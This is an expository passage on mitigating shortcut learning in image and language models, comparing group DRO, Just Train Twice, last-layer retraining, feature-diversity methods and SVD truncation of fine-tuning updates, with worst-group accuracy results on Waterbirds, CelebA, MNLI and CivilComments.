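The most direct method is to weaken the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the training data. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 100%, 95% (the usual share) or 50% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, 73.8% and 91.9%, respectively.

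Removing the shortcut from the training images worked less well than balancing it. A network trained on birds against plain grey backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 95.5% on other grey-background images, but only 75.2% on birds in natural scenes. Its training images contained no scenery, so it had no chance to learn to ignore natural backgrounds.

To use this method, a developer has to know the shortcut in advance and be able to collect or make examples in which it fails. The new examples can also introduce another shortcut, as happened when BERT learned from the HANS templates to reject passive sentences.

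### Training for the worst group

If new examples are hard to get, a developer can give more weight to the exceptions already in the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so the 56 Waterbirds images of waterbirds on land carry only 1.2% of the weight. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which chooses the weights *θ* to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

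minimise over *θ*: max over groups *g* of (1/*n_g*) Σ loss(*θ*; *x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the *n_g* training examples in group *g*. Like worst-group accuracy, this maximum limits how bad the average can get, so lowering it protects against every change in the groups' proportions.

Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.1 on matched images and 2.0 on mismatched ones, while another has a loss of 0.4 on both. When 95% of the images match, the classifiers' average losses are 0.195 and 0.4, so ordinary training selects the first. Group DRO compares their worst-group losses, 2.0 and 0.4, and selects the second.

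This choice doesn't arise when a large network fits every training example. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, which satisfies both objectives even if the network has memorised the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO brought little or no benefit on two of three datasets until they prevented this close fit, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large weights. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training, then for group DRO. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. In MNLI the shortcut is a negation word, which often accompanies contradictions.

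| Dataset | Trained to convergence | Stopped early | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0%, 76.9% | 6.7%, 86.0% | 21.3%, 84.6% |
| CelebA | 41.1%, 41.1% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 37.8%, 86.7% |
| MNLI | 65.7%, 66.4% | 66.0%, 77.7% | No improvement |

When a network cannot fit all its training data, ordinary training fits the rare group poorly. On Waterbirds with a strong regularization penalty, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% for ordinary training and 97.5% for group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by only about 1 to 3 points.

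The penalised Waterbirds network still generalised worst on the smallest group, where accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. This adds about eight times as much for a group of 56 images as for one of 3,498, so training puts more weight on the small group.

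Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A developer who has those labels can instead discard data until the groups are equal in size. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of 4,795 images, yet Kirichenko and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. The gap is wider on MNLI (68.9% versus 77.7%), perhaps because the model could have learned more from the discarded sentences than from the discarded images.

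### Finding the exceptions automatically

Group labels are expensive. For CivilComments, someone has to record every identity that each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the labels on the training data with the mistakes of an early model:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
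3. Train a second model on data in which each of those examples appears many times and every other example appears once.

This method works if the first model has learned the shortcut and little else. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training data. If the first stage runs for too long, the model also fits the exceptions to the shortcut, and its mistakes become less informative.

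Across two image and two text datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. On MNLI, it closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the gain comes from correcting class imbalance. The first model also misclassified many waterbirds on water, because waterbirds are the rarer class. Leaving those images out of the repeated set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. On CivilComments the method reached 69.3%, but Koh and colleagues had reached 69.2% just by sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

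Researchers on language have used a related idea, in which a weak model learns the shortcut and the main model learns mostly from what the weak one gets wrong. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared several versions on BERT. In one of them, debiased focal loss, each example's loss has the weight

(1 − *p_b*)^*γ*,

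where *p_b* is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With *γ* = 2, an example to which the weak model gives 95% has a weight of 0.0025 and one to which it gives 5% has a weight of 0.90, about 360 times as much.

The weak model can be a very small version of BERT, in which case researchers don't have to specify the shortcut. With such a model, debiased focal loss raised BERT's accuracy from 38.9% to 75.3% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. On the pairs where the subsequence shortcut misleads, the best version raised accuracy from 6.5% to 57.6%. These gains are large, but accuracy on HANS also varies a lot between ordinary fine-tuning runs of BERT, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points on the overlap pairs.

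### Memorisation and loss trajectories

An example can be hard because it lacks the shortcut or because its target feature is unusual, as when a bird is in an odd pose. A single difficulty score does not distinguish these causes. In June 2026, Fazla and Hashemi proposed a way to separate them. They build on research into memorisation, the extent to which a network's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example. Measuring memorisation directly is slow, so they estimate it from the example's average loss during training.

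One method first trains a network to learn the shortcut by giving more weight to the examples it fits most easily. It then freezes that network and trains a second one, adding the second network's scores to the logarithm of the first network's probabilities. Suppose the first network gives an image of a waterbird on water a 95% probability of being a waterbird. The combined answer is already right, so the second network has little to learn from that image. If the first network gives a waterbird on land only a 5% probability, the second network's score for "waterbird" must exceed its score for the other class by more than ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to correct the answer.

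High loss in the first network indicates that an image lacks the shortcut, and high loss in the second indicates that it has a difficult target feature. The algorithm selects images without the shortcut first, fills any remaining places with other images and trains an ordinary network on the selected set. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the algorithm kept 10% of the data. The results in every column except the last come from ordinary training with the classes weighted equally.

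| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Selected 10% | Group DRO, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| MetaShift photographs | 73.2% | 66.0% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| UrbanCars-B photographs | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.3% | 71.3% |

The selection used no group labels, yet it matched or beat group DRO on all four datasets. However, group DRO is a weak comparison on the coloured digits, because ordinary training with the groups weighted equally reached 81.5%. The method also assumes that a network learns the shortcut first. If the target feature were easier to learn, as in some of the optimiser experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues, the first network would learn the target instead. All of these tests used images, so they don't show how well the method would work on language models.

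Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on data chosen in a similar way. They started from sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In their simplified attention model, this optimiser learns features at more even speeds than gradient descent does. But a version for language models took more than six times as long as the usual optimiser and used about twice the memory, so they looked for a less demanding way to get the same effect.

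Researchers briefly trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on MathInstruct, which contains 262,000 maths problems with solutions. They recorded each example's loss at five points during training and split the examples into two clusters by how their loss changed. About 38% were in the higher-loss cluster. Repeating those examples in the fine-tuning data improved all four of the larger models tested, which had between 0.6 and 2.7 billion weights. The largest relative gain in accuracy on maths tests was 18%, which would, for example, raise a model's accuracy from 20% to 23.6%.

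Extra training does not explain the improvement, since repeating the same number of random examples left accuracy about the same and repeating easy examples lowered it. But none of the tests measured reliance on a shortcut. The gains could also have come simply from more training on the high-loss problems, without any change in shortcut use. For language models, the evidence that finding exceptions reduces shortcut use still comes mainly from the older experiments on BERT.

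### Retraining the output layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its output layer with a new one trained on a small held-out set in which all the groups were equally common. The new layer is a linear classifier, so training it takes minutes on one processor, even for a large image dataset. Kumar and colleagues used the opposite order, training the output layer first to protect pretrained features.

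The table compares worst-group accuracy across methods. The networks are ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Repeating early mistakes | For tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | For training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
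| New output layer | For a held-out set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each image dataset, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MNLI.

The success of this method shows that the network had already learned the target feature. The new layer can only take a weighted sum of the frozen layers' outputs, and the background in the balanced data carries no information about the bird. The new layer therefore could not have reached 92.9% accuracy in the worst group unless those outputs already distinguished the birds. Further evidence comes from the network trained with no mismatched images, whose worst-group accuracy rose to 94% on birds against plain grey.

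Kirichenko and colleagues found that a Waterbirds network's raw scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. For example, if the bird contributes 2 units towards "waterbird" and a forest background contributes 3 units towards "landbird", the network predicts "landbird" by a margin of 1 unit. Replacing the output layer with one that halves the background's influence changes the prediction to "waterbird", by a margin of 0.5 units, without changing the features.

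The Waterbirds network started from ImageNet weights, so much of its ability to detect bird features may have come from pretraining. To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained networks from random weights on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new linear classifier could decode the harder image almost as well as a network trained on that image alone. Decoding remained possible when the digit always matched the label and the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, even though the original networks had 0% worst-group accuracy.

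Training a new output layer failed when the harder image was a car or truck and the digit always matched the label, because the network had not learned enough about the vehicles for the new layer to use. Shah and colleagues' result therefore holds when the shortcut has no exceptions and is much simpler than the target, but a few exceptions are enough for the network to learn something about both features.

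Reliance on texture is also harder to correct by retraining only the output layer. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the output layer of an ImageNet network on pictures whose original textures had been replaced. Among pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the share that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the retextured pictures gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve performance on the group where the model does worst but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

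### Making models use different features

If a network has not learned the target feature at all, training has to change. Ordinary ensembles do not solve this, because Shah and colleagues found that separately trained networks all chose the same simple feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained a set of models together with a penalty for responding to the same parts of the input. In outline, the loss is

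Σ loss(*f_i*) + *λ* Σ alignment(∇ₓ*f_i*, ∇ₓ*f_j*),

where the second sum covers every pair of models and ∇ₓ*f_i* lists how strongly model *i*'s output responds to each input value. On the digit and vehicle pictures, two models that used only the digit would both respond to the top half, so the penalty would push one of them towards the vehicle.

The researchers reported better results than earlier methods on biased image data. But the penalty produces a set of candidates, and the paper argues that choosing among them requires information beyond examples from a single source, such as several training environments or counterfactual examples. The approach also depends on useful features to start from. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes the models as linear classifiers on a fixed feature extractor and argues that the method fails without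 a pretrained one.

Yunis proposed a way to train new features from random weights, in a thesis posted in August 2026. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

*W* = Σ *σᵢ* *uᵢ* *vᵢ*ᵀ.

Each *vᵢ* is a direction in the layer's input, *uᵢ* is the corresponding direction in its output, and *σᵢ* is the strength of the connection between them. The method assumes that the strongest directions carry the features the network relies on most.

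1. Train a network and find the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix.
2. Collect these directions as the columns of a matrix *V*.
3. Train a new network, replacing each gradient ∇*W* with ∇*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ) and removing the same directions from the weights.
4. Add the new network's three strongest directions to *V* and repeat.

For example, if the blocked direction is the first of two inputs, a gradient of (5, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.2), leaving only the signal from the weaker input.

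Yunis tested this on Shah and colleagues' pictures with a small fully connected network. In the early rounds, swapping the digits for those of the other class made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures. The networks learned to use the vehicles without group labels or any exceptions in the data. But ordinary validation error also rose, because vehicles are harder to recognise than digits. A developer who chose the round with the best validation score would therefore choose a network that relied on digits.

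Blocking earlier directions did not scale well. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, then trained linear probes on their features to classify a different set of photographs. Ensembles trained with blocking reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A network can satisfy the restriction by learning the same features in a different order, which changes its weights but not its function.

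Penalising networks for treating the same pairs of images as similar avoids that problem, and it raised accuracy to 35.7%. The penalty did not help in language modelling when Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on simplified encyclopedia articles. The loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 for ordinary ensembles. The penalty made the transformers' internal representations differ, but their predictions stayed much the same. Penalising similar predictions or giving more weight to an earlier model's mistakes changed the loss by no more than 0.03, about the size of the variation between runs.

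### Truncating the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit a language model after fine-tuning, without further training. For each weight matrix they calculate the change that fine-tuning made, decompose it and keep only the *k* strongest directions:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base) = Σ *σᵢ* *uᵢ* *vᵢ*ᵀ

*W*(new) = *W*(base) + *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + … + *σₖuₖvₖ*ᵀ.

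If the change to a matrix has 1,000 directions and the developer keeps 10%, the new matrix includes only the 100 strongest.

A June 2026 study tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used CivilComments, where the shortcut is identity words, and three datasets where the shortcut is wording shared between two texts: MNLI, QQP (whether two questions mean the same) and FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim).

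The group gap shrank in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The reductions ranged from 23% for Gemma on MNLI to 68% for the smallest Qwen model on CivilComments. The abstract gives a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the directions worked best.

Keeping the weakest directions instead of the strongest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. Sun and Troitskii also compared truncation with LoRA at ranks from 16 to 256 on CivilComments. LoRA limits the number of directions from the start of training. At the same accuracy, truncation gave a smaller gap than LoRA for all three models, though its advantage was smaller for larger models. LoRA at low ranks sometimes had a small gap too, but only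 because it had not learned the task as well.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning puts broadly useful patterns in the strong directions and less consistent ones, including shortcuts, in the weak directions. They infer this from how the models behave after truncation and did not examine what the directions represent. The strengths show no obvious division between task and shortcut. Truncation could also reduce the gap by returning the model partway to its state before fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much each effect contributes. Comparing truncation with the weight averaging of Wortsman and colleagues, which shrinks all directions equally, would help to separate the two effects.

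In a control experiment, Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative film review. After fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model scored 51% on a test set where the marker was uninformative, with a group gap of 83 points. Keeping only 5% of the directions raised accuracy to 87% and reduced the gap to about 4 points, but this almost exactly restored the original model, which scored 88%. Sun and Troitskii argue that fine-tuning could learn only the marker, so there was no useful part of the update to keep. But the words of the reviews also predicted the label, so it is more likely that the marker was so easy to learn that the model learned little else.

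Sun and Troitskii remove weak directions to get rid of a shortcut, whereas Yunis blocks strong ones. The two approaches may be compatible because the shortcuts differ in strength. The digit in Yunis's pictures always predicts the label, so it should dominate the weights, but an identity word in CivilComments is only a weak clue. If this explanation is right, a developer would need to know how dominant a shortcut is before deciding which directions to remove.

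### Group labels used for tuning

Several methods avoid group labels in training but use them to choose settings such as the learning rate, the length of training or the weight on difficult examples. Liu and colleagues measured how much using the labels this way matters for their own method; for Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one; and for CVaR DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever fraction of the examples is currently hardest. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy when they chose the settings by average validation accuracy and when they chose them by worst-group validation accuracy.

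| Method | Waterbirds, average then worst group | CelebA, average then worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating early mistakes | 62.5%, 86.7% | 40.6%, 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1%, 78.0% | 24.4%, 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0%, 75.9% | 36.1%, 64.4% |

Ordinary training with settings chosen for the worst group scored 72.6% and 47.2%. All three methods scored lower than that when tuned without group labels. Tuning can require few labels, since 119 labelled images were enough for the first method on Waterbirds. But labelling the groups still requires knowing the shortcut.

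Sun and Troitskii's method has the same limitation. Truncation needs no labels, but they measured the gap on data with balanced groups and reported the best result among the settings that kept accuracy within 2 points. A developer without such data would not know how many directions to keep, and might reduce the gap by less.

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should use them for training as well as for tuning. Their results support this. Both methods they compared used group labels only for the validation set, and training a new output layer on that labelled data worked better on all four datasets than repeating the training examples that a model got wrong early on.

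### Debiased models that still encode the shortcut

A model can stop relying on a shortcut in its answers but still encode it in its representations. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this by training linear probes to detect word overlap from the representations of their debiased BERT models. They measured description length with Voita and Titov's method and reported it as compression. This is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without the probe, divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

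For MNLI, compression was 1.9 in the pretrained model, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. The probe had 18,542 training examples, so encoding the labels took about 9,800 bits with the pretrained model, 5,800 after ordinary fine-tuning and as few as 3,800 after debiasing. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods by raising *γ* from 1 to 4 made the shortcut still easier to extract.

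The pattern was less consistent on SNLI, another inference dataset, where two methods improved accuracy on HANS without making overlap easier to extract. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively correlated in one, negation words in MNLI. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would pass a conventional significance test on its own.

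Debiasing still helped these models, which did much better on the misleading HANS pairs. A model may need to detect word overlap to discount it, and the weak-model methods encourage the main model to distinguish overlapping pairs from others. Retraining the output layer likewise leaves information about the background in the features and changes only how much it affects the prediction. This information becomes a risk if someone fine-tunes the model again on data where the shortcut works. Lovering and colleagues found that when a feature is easier to extract, a model needs more counter-examples to avoid relying on it, so a debiased model could return to the shortcut more readily than an ordinary one.
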